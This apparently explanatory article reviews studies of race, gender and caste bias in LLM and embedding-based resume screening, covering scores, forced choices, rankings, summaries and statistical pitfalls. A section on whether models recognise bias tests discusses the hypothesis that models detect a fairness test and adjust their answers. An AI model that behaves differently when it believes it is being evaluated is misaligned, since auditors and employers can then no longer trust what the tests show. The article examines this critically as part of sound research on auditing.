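Webster then wrote two resumes for service workers with no finance experience and submitted them for the finance job. One was normal and well written, and the other was full of finance terms used absurdly, such as overhearing conversations about working capital. Grok gave the normal one 15 and the absurd one 92. The slow version of Le Chat gave them 10 and 89.5, while the fast versions of ChatGPT and Gemini scored both low.

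Grok is Webster's main example of false neutrality, because its average scores for the finance and HR resumes were the same with every group's names as with none. It did score some resumes differently, giving the ordinary service worker's only 15, but it seems to have rewarded finance vocabulary and given a high score to almost anything that sounded professional. On the weak fraud-prevention resume, its scores were 0.6 to 4.8 points lower with names than without, depending on the group, though Webster does not list any of these differences among the results that survived correction. The identical averages on the other two resumes may therefore partly reflect scores that were already near their ceiling.

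Castleman and colleagues tested models' competence on a larger scale, with resumes for 186 real job advertisements. They made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications, so they knew which candidate in each pair was better. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of pairs, but many other models did so in less than 95%, and mistakes were more common when the resumes were similar.

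A tester can build the same check into a bias test by removing one required qualification from each base resume and rescoring it with the same prompt. If that lowers the average score by 8 points and changing the name moves it by 0.2, the name matters little compared with a qualification. If removing the qualification also moves the score by only 0.2 points, the small name gap is almost no evidence of fairness.

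## Does it matter whether the model scores, decides or ranks?

A hiring tool can score each resume, answer yes or no, choose between two candidates or rank a longer list. The same small preference can look different in each format. Suppose a model would rate a resume 4.1 out of 5 under one name and 3.9 under another if it could use decimals. If it has to use whole numbers, it gives both versions a 4. If it shortlists everything above 3, it accepts both. But if it has to choose between the two, it may pick the higher-rated version every time. A test based on forced choices would then show an overwhelming bias that would not appear in a test based on scores or yes-or-no decisions.

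Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, tested 22 models from 2025 or earlier on both choosing between resumes and scoring them. Each model read a job description and two resumes from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and chose the better candidate. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again. Across 70 occupations, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and the preference was significant in every model. But when the models scored the resumes one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average score was only negligibly higher.

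The 56.9% figure also makes the preference for women look larger than it is. The models compared each pair of resumes twice, with the names swapped the second time. A model that ignored the names would pick the same resume both times, and so choose each gender once. To reach 56.9%, the models had to choose the woman both times in about 14% of pairs, or somewhat more if they sometimes chose the man both times.

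Forcing a model to choose between equally qualified candidates also creates arbitrary winners. Castleman and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they decline to choose between such candidates. For software engineering resumes, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined in 99% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B in only 18%. When models did choose, they sometimes cited better formatting even though both resumes were formatted similarly.

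If the prompt doesn't allow the model to decline to choose, something other than the candidates' names may break a tie. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", several models slightly preferred Candidate A, which would have looked like a preference for men. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the models chose the two genders equally often.

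### Scores that fall while the decision stays the same

In November 2026, Roy, Majumdar and Deb compared six formats on the same resumes in *Can AI Judge You?*. For each of 14 job descriptions in India, they had a model write a resume that met every requirement. They made 14 more versions of each resume by removing one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones, for a total of 210 resumes. Fifteen reviewers with experience in the fields compared some of the versions, and about 80% of their judgments agreed with the intended order.

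Four open-weight models judged the resumes in six formats, with 20 calls per resume: a yes-or-no decision, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the model judged the resume less favorably after three required qualifications were removed.

| Model | Yes or no | Category, 1 to 5 | Score, 0 to 100 |
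|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 13 | 14 |

For a backend software engineer job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the resume lost three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when it gained three preferred ones. Yet the model shortlisted every version every time. An employer would learn almost nothing from a yes-or-no test of names with this model and job, because a name would probably have to matter more than three required qualifications to change a decision.

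The checklist was not a reliable substitute. MiniMax-M3 noticed only 26% of the missing required qualifications, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro noticed 87%.

Scores are more sensitive, but the same score can correspond to different decisions in different models. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cutoff score that best separated the resumes it would shortlist from those it would reject. The cutoff was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. MiniMax-M3 therefore tends to shortlist a resume it scores at 65, while GPT-OSS-120B tends to reject one it gives the same score.

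The researchers also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, disadvantaged groups that the constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. With 80 named versions of each resume, they found no statistically significant association between surname type and either scores or shortlisting.

Individual scores still differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B gave a resume missing two required qualifications 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname the researchers linked to a Scheduled Caste or Tribe, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave another resume 78 under Sneha Yadav, whose surname they also linked to a protected group, and 55 under Sneha Jha. The researchers chose these examples after seeing thousands of scores, and ordinary instability in the scores would produce some large gaps in both directions. The examples are not evidence of caste bias,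 though the non-significant average difference doesn't rule out a small effect.

A parallel test used 400 first names associated with White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. It gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's resume a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

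### Can the direction of bias change with the format?

In these examples, some preferences appear in one format but not in another. More troubling, a study of charitable aid suggests that a model may favour a group in one format and penalise it in another. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, varied the claimants' names, and gave the appeals to 14 models. When the models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Asian claimants scored 0.05 points higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places lower than White claimants, and there was no clear difference between Black and White claimants.

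These effects are tiny. A difference of 0.067 places amounts to losing about one place in every 15 rankings. But if the direction of bias depends on the format, that could explain why earlier tests of the same models contradicted each other, as Lukk argued.

In September 2026, Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each field, they took 12 synthetic applications from Morla and colleagues' benchmark and put 40 names on each. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four with ties allowed.

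Some of these groups, or bundles, were transparent: the same application appeared four times under names associated with four races. Others were disguised, with four applications of different quality, so the names were no longer the only difference. One disguised bundle can't show bias, because the White applicant may simply have the best resume. A balanced set can. Here is the smallest set that gives each group every quality level and every position once:

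| Bundle | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong, White | Good, Black | Fair, Hispanic | Weak, Asian |
| 2 | Good, Hispanic | Strong, Asian | Weak, White | Fair, Black |
| 3 | Fair, Asian | Weak, Hispanic | Strong, Black | Good, White |
| 4 | Weak, Black | Fair, White | Good, Asian | Strong, Hispanic |

Averaging over the four bundles cancels out differences in quality and position, so any remaining difference between groups comes from the names or from noise.

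In their main analysis, Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants, and women with men, in each field and format. None of the 36 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

In hiring, the models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones, about half the advantage Lukk found. The 95% interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so the result would have been significant on its own. It may be a real but very small preference. When the researchers let two of the models reason before answering, the advantage in those models fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points. In shortlisting, the callback rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

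The first set of hiring rankings was too small to settle the question. Black applicants ranked 0.03 places higher than White ones, but the interval ran from −0.15 to 0.20, which easily included an effect of the size Lukk had reported. After seeing this result, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 bundles to the original 150. The estimate from all 750 bundles was 0.008 places, and an equivalence test put any gap below 0.052 places in either direction, inside the margin of 0.067 that they had set in advance from Lukk's result.

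That bound is good evidence against a ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring. But it compares Black with White applicants, whereas the penalty in the aid study was for Asian claimants. It also doesn't cover lending or triage, where the smallest gaps the test could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, so a reversal could still appear when a model must put everyone in a strict order.

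They also gave Lukk's original appeals to the five newer models. Both effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. Something about the aid appeals may produce the reversal, but this replication is too imprecise to show it.

In one of the researchers' own checks, a reversal appeared by mistake because Black names had been put on weaker applications. When the rating instructions were reworded, the models seemed to rate Black applicants about a third of a standard deviation lower than White ones. Under the original wording, the applications given Black names in this check had averaged 2.96, and those given White names 3.39. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the rewording was −0.01 standard deviations.

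### Why identical resumes end in ties

The models tied all four candidates in every transparent bundle. Lukk found a similar pattern when models divided $10,000 among claimants. Where race varied, the typical model gave everyone an equal share in all the transparent bundles but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and other groups rose from $36 in transparent bundles to $121 in disguised ones.

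Lukk suggested that models might detect a bias test and adjust their answers, though he also noted that splitting the money equally is correct when only the claimants' names differ. To support the first explanation, he pointed out that models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the claimant's need. But many people would consider that cause relevant, so the comparison doesn't show that race triggers the equal splits.

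In a better comparison, Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models one application under four names from the same racial group, varying only a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models tied these candidates 100% of the time too. The ties therefore don't depend on race, and they can be explained without a hidden preference, because the prompt allowed equal ranks and the applications were equal.

The rise from $36 to $121 may also be partly noise. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap and ignored its direction, so random differences could not cancel out between models. Allocations vary more when the appeals differ, which would make the average larger even without bias. Testing disguised bundles with names from only one group, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, would show how much this variation adds to the average.

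### Do models recognise the test?

In a new conversation, Vohra and Ravikiran also showed each model a request it had already answered and asked what the request was for. They asked this both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with a fairness test among the options. The table shows how often the models called the request a test of fairness or bias.

| Request | Open question | Multiple choice |
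|---|---|---|
| Same application, names from four races | 89% | 100% |
| Same application, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% |
| Different applications, names from four races | 2% | 70% |
| Different applications, names from one group | 5% | 74% |
| One application | 0% | 10% to 96%, by model |

The multiple-choice question was leading, since models chose the fairness option for 74% of the bundles that had no racial contrast. The open question is more informative, although the researchers classified its answers with a keyword rule that they had not checked against human judgment.

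The 89% shows that models can identify a transparent comparison as a test when asked. The question came after the ranking, so the figure doesn't show whether they had already identified the test while ranking the candidates. It also doesn't show that recognition changed the rankings. Every bundle that models usually recognised as a test also contained identical applications, so the ties could have come from recognition, the identical applications or both.

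*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) argues that models may answer differently when a prompt resembles a common bias test simply because similar tests were in their training data. Even a change in behaviour, then, would not prove that a model had detected that it was being tested.

Employers can infer little from a tie in a transparent bundle about how a model will treat real applicants, who almost never submit identical resumes. Single applications and lists of varied candidates are much closer to normal use, and models hardly ever described those as fairness tests. This makes it less likely that the gaps in those formats were small because the models knew they were being tested, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

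### Position effects

The order in which candidates were listed had a clearer effect on Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings than any name did. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 places higher on average (interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to gaining one place in every nine rankings. In standard deviations, the position effect was 0.094, and the largest demographic difference was 0.049. The gap between these two estimates could be due to chance, so the data don't establish that position matters more.

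Most of Rozado's models also favoured the candidate listed first, as did Chen and Xiao's models in forced choices. Roy and colleagues found the opposite, with all four of their models picking the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the models chose from four resumes, shown in all 24 possible orders, they were most likely to pick the strongest when it came last.

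The quality of the resumes may explain some of the disagreement. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three older, small models on resumes in four quality tiers. The models favoured the first candidate when both resumes were strong and the second when both were weaker, though the quality level at which the preference switched varied by model. But quality doesn't easily explain the results of Roy and colleagues, who found that being listed last helped both when weaker rivals lacked required qualifications and when the strongest resume had extra ones. They also used different models and prompts, so the difference in results could come from resume quality, the models or the prompts.

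A tester therefore can't correct for position by assuming that the first candidate always gets the same advantage. The usual remedy is to show the candidates in every order and average the results. This keeps a position effect from being mistaken for a preference between names, but it can also hide a real preference.

An example from Yin and colleagues shows how. In it, a model gives candidate A a value of 5.0 and candidate B a value of 5.1, then adds 0.2 to whoever is listed first. Without randomness, each candidate wins when listed first (5.2 against 5.1 for A, 5.3 against 5.0 for B). Each therefore wins half the time, which hides the higher value the model gives B. If the model also adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first candidate's value, B wins 87.5% of the time when listed first and 37.5% when listed second, or 62.5% overall.

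If position decides the model's choice at temperature zero, a test that compares the same resume under two names would miss any preference between the names. Yin and colleagues recommend repeating such comparisons many times at a higher temperature. When they did this with resumes, one was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival, even though position had decided the choice at temperature zero.

### Do different bias tests agree on which models are worse?

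*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) describes ten tests of occupational gender bias run on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The tests ranged from direct questions about stereotypes to free writing, yes-or-no decisions and forced choices between job candidates. In two of the tests, almost every answer was neutral. The paper reports that the other eight all detected bias.

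That count overstates the evidence because, for each test, the researchers averaged the size of the models' biases regardless of direction, and such an average will be above zero even if the scores are pure noise. Five tests provide stronger evidence, because their average bias kept the same direction in at least 95% of resamples.

The tests did not agree on which models were more biased. Guey and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the tests rank the models identically and close to 0 when their rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.07 (p = 0.83), lower than the average of about 0.12 that random rankings would give.

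One possible reason is that the tests are too short to rank such similar models. The hiring test had only 12 items. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, several tests became more internally consistent, but they still didn't agree with one another. The researchers conclude that the tests probably measure different things. With so few models, they can rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement.

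The direction of bias also depended on the format. When models had to choose between equal candidates, they picked women about 68% of the time. When they wrote freely about people in different occupations, they tended to follow male stereotypes. Their yes-or-no decisions favored neither gender overall. In a further test, on social class, models that had to choose picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. The researchers left out race because models now answer direct questions about it so neutrally that little is left to rank. These results may therefore not apply to racial bias.

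Claude Sonnet 4 refused every forced choice between a man and a woman, on the grounds that names alone were not enough to decide. Guey and colleagues removed the model from the ranking instead of recording its bias as zero, and recommend that testers report refusals as a separate outcome.

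## How are tools tested that only search or summarise resumes?

An embedding-based search tool gives each resume a number, sorts the resumes by that number and passes the top of the list to a recruiter. It always ranks the candidates, and almost never produces a tie. A summarising tool produces only text. Neither tool makes the hiring decision, but a recruiter may never open a resume that the search ranked low, and may know a candidate only from the summary.

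### Ranking by similarity

An embedding is a vector, and texts with related content have vectors that point in similar directions. To compare a resume $r$ with a job advertisement $d$, the tool calculates their cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(r, d) = \frac{\sum_k r_k d_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k r_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k d_k^2}}.$$

The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the advertisement is (3, 4) and the resume is (4, 3), the similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5), or 0.96.

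Differences between resumes are usually much smaller than this scale suggests. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that resumes from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from other occupations. Suppose an employer considers the top three of these invented applicants:

| Applicant | Similarity | Rank |
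|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7421 | 1 |
| B | 0.7398 | 2 |
| C | 0.7385 | 3 |
| D | 0.7379 | 4 |
| E | 0.7362 | 5 |

If a different name lowers C's similarity by 0.0009, to 0.7376, D takes C's place above the cut-off. That change is only about 2% of the average difference in similarity between the right occupation and the wrong one. If D's similarity had been 0.7300, C would have kept the place. A cue's effect on an applicant's chances therefore depends both on how far it moves the similarity and on how close together the applicants' similarities are near the cut-off.

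### What the 85.1% figure counts

Wilson and Caliskan ran the best-known test of this kind, and press reports often misquote its main result. They used 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations, including chief executive and secondary school teacher. The three embedding models they tested were all based on Mistral 7B, a language model from 2023, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

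The researchers made 80 versions of every resume, each with a different first name. They used 20 names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The surname was always Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The 20 teaching resumes, for example, became 1,600 versions. For each of the 52 teaching jobs, the 160 versions with the highest similarity (the top 10%) counted as selected.

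A chi-square test then checked whether the selected versions were evenly divided between the groups. It compares the observed number from each group, $O$, with the number expected under an even split, $E$:

$$\chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O - E)^2}{E}.$$

Wilson and Caliskan ran one test for each model and occupation, 27 in all. White names were significantly over-represented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%, with no significant difference in the other 6.3%. (Neither 8.6% nor 6.3% is a possible share of 27 tests, so there must be a small error in the tally or an unexplained step in the counting.)

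The 85.1% is thus a share of statistical tests. It isn't the share of White-named applicants who advanced, and it says nothing about how much better their chances were. If each test combined all the jobs in an occupation, as seems likely, the teaching test covered 52 × 160 = 8,320 selections. Suppose 4,285 of them had White names and 4,035 had Black names. Then

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(4285 - 4160)^2}{4160} + \frac{(4035 - 4160)^2}{4160} \approx 7.5,$$

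and the p-value is about 0.006. The selection rates would be 10.3% and 9.7%. If every test came out like this one, the headline figure would be 100%.

The chi-square test also ignores the clustering of results by name. Every resume is tested with the same 80 names, so if a model favours a few of them, the difference between groups can be statistically significant even when race has no general effect.

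The misquotations began with loose wording in the University of Washington's press release, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), which reported that the models favoured White names "85% of the time". People of Color in Tech's *AI Resume Screening Tools Biased Against Black Male Names, Study Finds* (2024) then reported that resumes with White men's names were "selected 85% of the time". The figure was for White names in general, not only men's, and it did not measure how often resumes were selected.

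In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, men's names came out ahead 51.9% of the time and women's 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reported that the models preferred men's names nearly 90% of the time. That figure probably comes from subtracting 11% from 100%, which counts every test without a significant difference as a win for men. The researchers' own policy summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model retrieval* (2025), also presents a share of tests as a selection rate when it says that Black men's names "were selected only 14.8% of the time" compared with Black women's.

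### Common names and short resumes

The direction of the result depended on how common the names were. In the main test, Wilson and Caliskan wanted to reproduce the names an employer would see. The US has about 5.5 times as many White residents as Black ones, so they chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black men's names in a very large collection of text. As a result, every comparison of White and Black names was also a comparison of common and rarer names. John, for instance, appears 222 million times in the collection, while Jackson, the most frequent of the Black men's names, appears 49 million times.

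The researchers then repeated the test with 40 White names that were about as common as the Black men's names. They also ran a version with only a name and a job title on each resume. The table shows the share of the 27 tests that significantly favoured each group.

| Test | White names | Black names | Men's names | Women's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resumes, White names more common | 85.1% | 8.6% | 51.9% | 11.1% |
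| Full resumes, names equally common | 22.2% | 51.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Name and job title only | 62.9% | 33.3% | 51.9% | 33.3% |

When the names were equally common, more than twice as many tests favoured Black names as White names, so the 85.1% can't be the effect of race alone. The second result doesn't isolate the effect of race either, because the new White names include Ethel, Mildred and Wilbert, which suggest a much older applicant. The list of White women's names also includes Elmer, which is usually a man's name. The frequency matching was also rough, because the count for May includes mentions of the month, and the full name Mohammad Williams appears only three times in the whole collection.

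How common a name is doesn't fully explain the results. The tools favoured Black women's names over Black men's in 66.7% of tests and Black men's over Black women's in 14.8%, even though the women's names were, if anything, rarer. They favoured White men's names over Black men's in all 27 tests, but those White names were more common.

When the resume was cut to a name and a title, the name became a much larger part of the text, and the share of gender tests with significant results rose from 63% to 85.2%. The whole increase came from tests that favoured women, while the race tests became more evenly divided. A shorter resume seems to give the name more influence without consistently favouring the same group.

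### When a missing line break matters as much as a name

Seshadri and colleagues also measured how far the rankings moved when they made changes unrelated to race or gender, which Wilson and Caliskan had not done. They tested four commercial embedding models (two from OpenAI, one from Cohere and one from Mistral) on 525 model-written resumes, 1,175 resumes from a public collection and 154 job postings.

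Seshadri and colleagues first repeated the chi-square approach and called the share of significant tests non-uniformity. An average of 3.66% of tests were significant when they tested each job posting separately, which is no more than chance could produce at a 5% threshold. The figure rose to 30.68% when they combined the postings for each occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the larger samples, which is another reason not to treat Wilson and Caliskan's 85.1% as a measure of how large a bias is.

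The favoured group also differed between models. White men most often had the largest number of resumes in the top 10% with Mistral's model, and White women did with Cohere's.

Their second measure, exclusion, follows individual resumes. It is the share of resumes in the top $n$ that drop out when the name changes:

$$\text{exclusion}_n = \frac{\text{number of top-}n\text{ resumes that fall below rank } n}{n}.$$

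With a shortlist of five, changing the name to one of another race or gender removed an average of 45.75% of the resumes. That looks like severe discrimination until one sees what other changes did. Swapping a name for another from the same group, matched for frequency, removed about as many resumes as swapping it for a name from a different group. Ten typing errors or the removal of all line breaks also displaced many candidates. These are the averages across models and shortlist lengths that the researchers report:

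| Change | Model-written resumes | Public collection |
|---|---|---|
| Name of another gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
| Name of another race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Line breaks removed | 28.0% | 15.4% |

With Mistral's model, removing the line breaks pushed 72.76% of resumes out of the top five, even though line breaks have no bearing on a candidate's qualifications.

The exclusion rate therefore can't be used to measure racial or gender bias. If candidates near the cut-off have similar scores, any edit to the text can unpredictably exclude many of them, and the same-group swaps suggest that this caused most of the exclusion.

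Comparing the two directions of a name swap can reveal bias within this instability. A model that is only erratic should drop about as many resumes in each direction. With model-written resumes and a shortlist of five, Mistral's model dropped 63.28% of resumes when a woman's name replaced a man's and 27.93% when a man's name replaced a woman's. This is good evidence that the model favoured men's names.

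The other three models dropped more resumes when women's names were changed to men's than the reverse. They also dropped more when White names were changed to Black names than the reverse, while Mistral's model again showed the opposite pattern. Averaging over both directions, or over all four models, would hide these differences.

Instability is a problem for applicants even when it favours no group, because a suitable candidate can lose a place over formatting. Deleting names would not solve this. A longer shortlist helps somewhat, though every model still dropped more than 12% of the top 100. Standardising the text might also help. In the system that Yashwant and colleagues audited, a language model puts each resume and job description into a structured form before the embedding model compares them. This should make line breaks matter less, but the name could still affect the language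 model's output.

Some systems produce more stable rankings. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2025* (2025) describes a competition in which systems matched job titles, including masculine and feminine forms of the same title in German and Spanish. The two best systems produced almost identical rankings for both forms without any special step to reduce bias. The average overlap was above 0.97, where 1 means identical. However, job titles are much simpler than resumes. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026) describes the following year's competition, which applied the same measure to rankings of whole resumes.

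Rankings can become more stable without becoming fairer. A November 2026 test of newer embedding models, *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, found that longer queries generally made rankings more stable, but their effect on the direction of gender bias varied by model. Nomic Embed v2's bias towards masculine forms was stronger when the text was longer.

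### Do summaries change with the name?

A summary has no rank or score, so the tester has to measure its wording. Seshadri and colleagues had six models summarise resumes under different names and measured five properties of the text, including length, how easy it was to read and how positive it sounded. They then ran paired t-tests and counted how many showed a significant difference.

Race made a difference far more often than gender. Up to about 20% of the tests were significant for race and at most 3% for gender. Mixtral 8x7B had the most differences by race, averaging 16.76%, while Command-R had none.

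These percentages are also shares of tests, not of candidates. The tests don't show how many candidates' summaries changed, or whether a recruiter would consider the changed ones worse. Seshadri and colleagues overlook this when they write that, in the worst case, 20% of the remaining candidates could be described in less preferable ways.

The researchers asked six human resources professionals to choose between pairs of summaries that deliberately differed in ways such as whether they included figures. Most had consistent preferences. This shows that the five measures can detect differences that matter to some recruiters, but it doesn't show that the differences caused by names were large enough to matter.

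In the study that produced nearly a million summaries, Nghiem and colleagues separated facts from evaluation by asking four models to write exactly four sentences per summary. The first three had to describe the applicant's experience using only the resume, and the fourth had to explain how that experience fitted the job. The models had to leave out the applicant's name, and almost always did.

On average, names hardly affected the summaries. Average length differed by less than one word between any two groups, and the difference in how positive the text sounded was negligible. The factual sentences stayed largely the same. The fourth sentence varied more, but mainly in a minority of cases, which is why the paper's title refers to "the tails", the extreme ends of a distribution.

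To find these cases, Nghiem and colleagues used software that rates a sentence's "agency", or how far it presents someone as active and in charge, from 0 to 1. They first ran each resume twice under the same name and found the difference in agency that only 5% of these repeats exceeded. Then they counted how often changing the name produced a larger difference. For the most affected pairs of groups, such differences were more common than in the repeats by a factor of 1.9 for Gemma, 1.8 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen. For GPT-4o-mini, the factor was at most 1.06.

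The changes can be so subtle that many human readers would hardly notice them. In one pair of summaries of the same candidate for chief executive, Llama mentioned "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's. The software rated the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90.

GPT-4o-mini had a low ratio even though its wording was less stable than Gemma's. Its agency ratings differed between names by an average of about 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for Gemma's. But they differed almost as much when the name stayed the same, so changing the name added little to the ordinary variation.

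The higher ratios for the other models don't prove that they responded to race or gender either. Running the same input twice often produced an identical sentence, but any change to the input might alter the wording. Swapping names within the same group, as Seshadri and colleagues did, would have given a better baseline, but each resume had only one name per group.

Nghiem and colleagues found that swapping names between racial groups caused large changes more often than swapping names within a group, and concluded that the demographic contrast was responsible. However, men and women of the same racial group shared a surname, so swaps within a group changed only the first name, while swaps between groups changed both names. The larger edit could explain at least part of the difference.

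### What the wording does to later decisions

Nghiem and colleagues then had two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, act as hiring managers and rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models read either the whole resume, only the evaluative sentence, or the full summary. Each applicant appeared in eight versions, one for each combination of race and gender.

When GPT-4o-mini read the resumes, Black and Hispanic women had the highest average rating, 5.66, and White men the lowest, 5.50. When it read the summaries instead, the averages for the eight groups were unsurprisingly almost equal, since the summaries no longer contained the names.

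Individual applicants' ratings still varied. To measure the effect on decisions, the researchers set a cut-off and calculated how often two versions of the same applicant fell on opposite sides of it. If $k$ of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs with different outcomes is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}.$$

If six versions pass and two fail, for example, 12 of the 28 pairs have different outcomes, which is a flip rate of 43%. The table shows the average flip rate for a cut-off of 6, using summaries written by Gemma, and the share of applicants whose highest and lowest ratings were at least 2 points apart.

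| What the model read | Flip rate, GPT-4o-mini | Flip rate, Gemma | 2+ points apart, GPT-4o-mini | 2+ points apart, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole resume | 5.6% | 2.9% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 4.4% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Decisions were much less stable when the model read only the evaluative sentence, but an employer is unlikely to use that sentence alone. With the full summary, the flip rate was slightly lower than with the resume for one model and slightly higher for the other. But among the tenth of applicants whose evaluative sentences varied most in agency, 15.2% had ratings at least 2 points apart when GPT-4o-mini read their full summaries, compared with 7.2% when it read their resumes.

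Comparing group averages would not reveal this instability, because no group consistently gains or loses. Nghiem and colleagues still consider it unfair, since an applicant's result can depend on the name. Their objection is reasonable, but their data suggest that the wording in these cases is often unstable even when the name stays the same. In between 72% and 88% of the cases where a new name caused an unusually large change in wording, running the model again without changing the name also did.

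An employer could use this overlap as a check by summarising each resume twice and sending the resume to a person if the two summaries differ substantially. This requires no information about race or gender, though it would miss cases where only a change of name has an effect. The person would need to read the resume itself, because human review of an AI's output is not a reliable safeguard. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people tended to follow the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations when choosing candidates.

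## Which groups have the tests found models to favour, and why do results differ?

When models released since 2024 judge resumes, most tests find either no gap or a small one in favour of women and Black applicants. Tests of older models disagree, sometimes about the same model. (The embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan tested mostly favoured White names, but they rank resumes by similarity and don't judge them.)

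### The first tests, in 2024

In March 2024, Bloomberg journalists had GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, repeatedly rank equally qualified resumes with names associated with different groups. For some jobs, including financial analyst, it ranked resumes with Black-sounding names first less often than those with other names.

*Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions* tested five models without using resumes. The study gave each model an applicant's first name, and in most cases a job title, and had it write an email announcing the hiring decision. The prompts did not specify what the decision was. The study counted acceptances in more than 2 million emails. Among six groups (Black, Hispanic and White men and women), the highest and lowest acceptance rates differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The paper describes acceptance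 rates as uniformly lowest for Hispanic men, but its main results show this for only three of the five models.

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 give scores from 0 to 100 to about 361,000 invented resumes for 20 entry-level jobs. They chose each resume's education, experience and skills at random and added a name that signalled race and gender. The table compares each group with White men who had similar resumes.

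| Group | Average score | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.38 | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.22 | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | −0.30 | −1.4 percentage points |

Black women scored higher than White women, while Black men scored lower than White men. These differences mostly cancel out when the scores are averaged over gender, so Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.07 points below White applicants.

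GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average difference of 0.3 points out of 100 can reflect larger drops for a small share of resumes. If every change were a single five-point drop, an average fall of 0.3 would mean that 6% of Black men's resumes lost five points, and some of those would fall below the cut-off. In 2025, the researchers published a version that added four newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their own summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, describes the same pattern of an advantage for women and a disadvantage for Black men.

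Gaebler and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs and found small advantages for women and for minority applicants, of about 0.2 standard deviations at most. They reported race and gender separately, so their results could partly hide a penalty that applied only to Black men.

### More realistic prompts

Next, Rozado had models choose between a man and a woman. They picked the woman more often in all 70 occupations, though the difference for carpenters could have been due to chance. Neither larger models nor models that reason before answering were less biased than the others.

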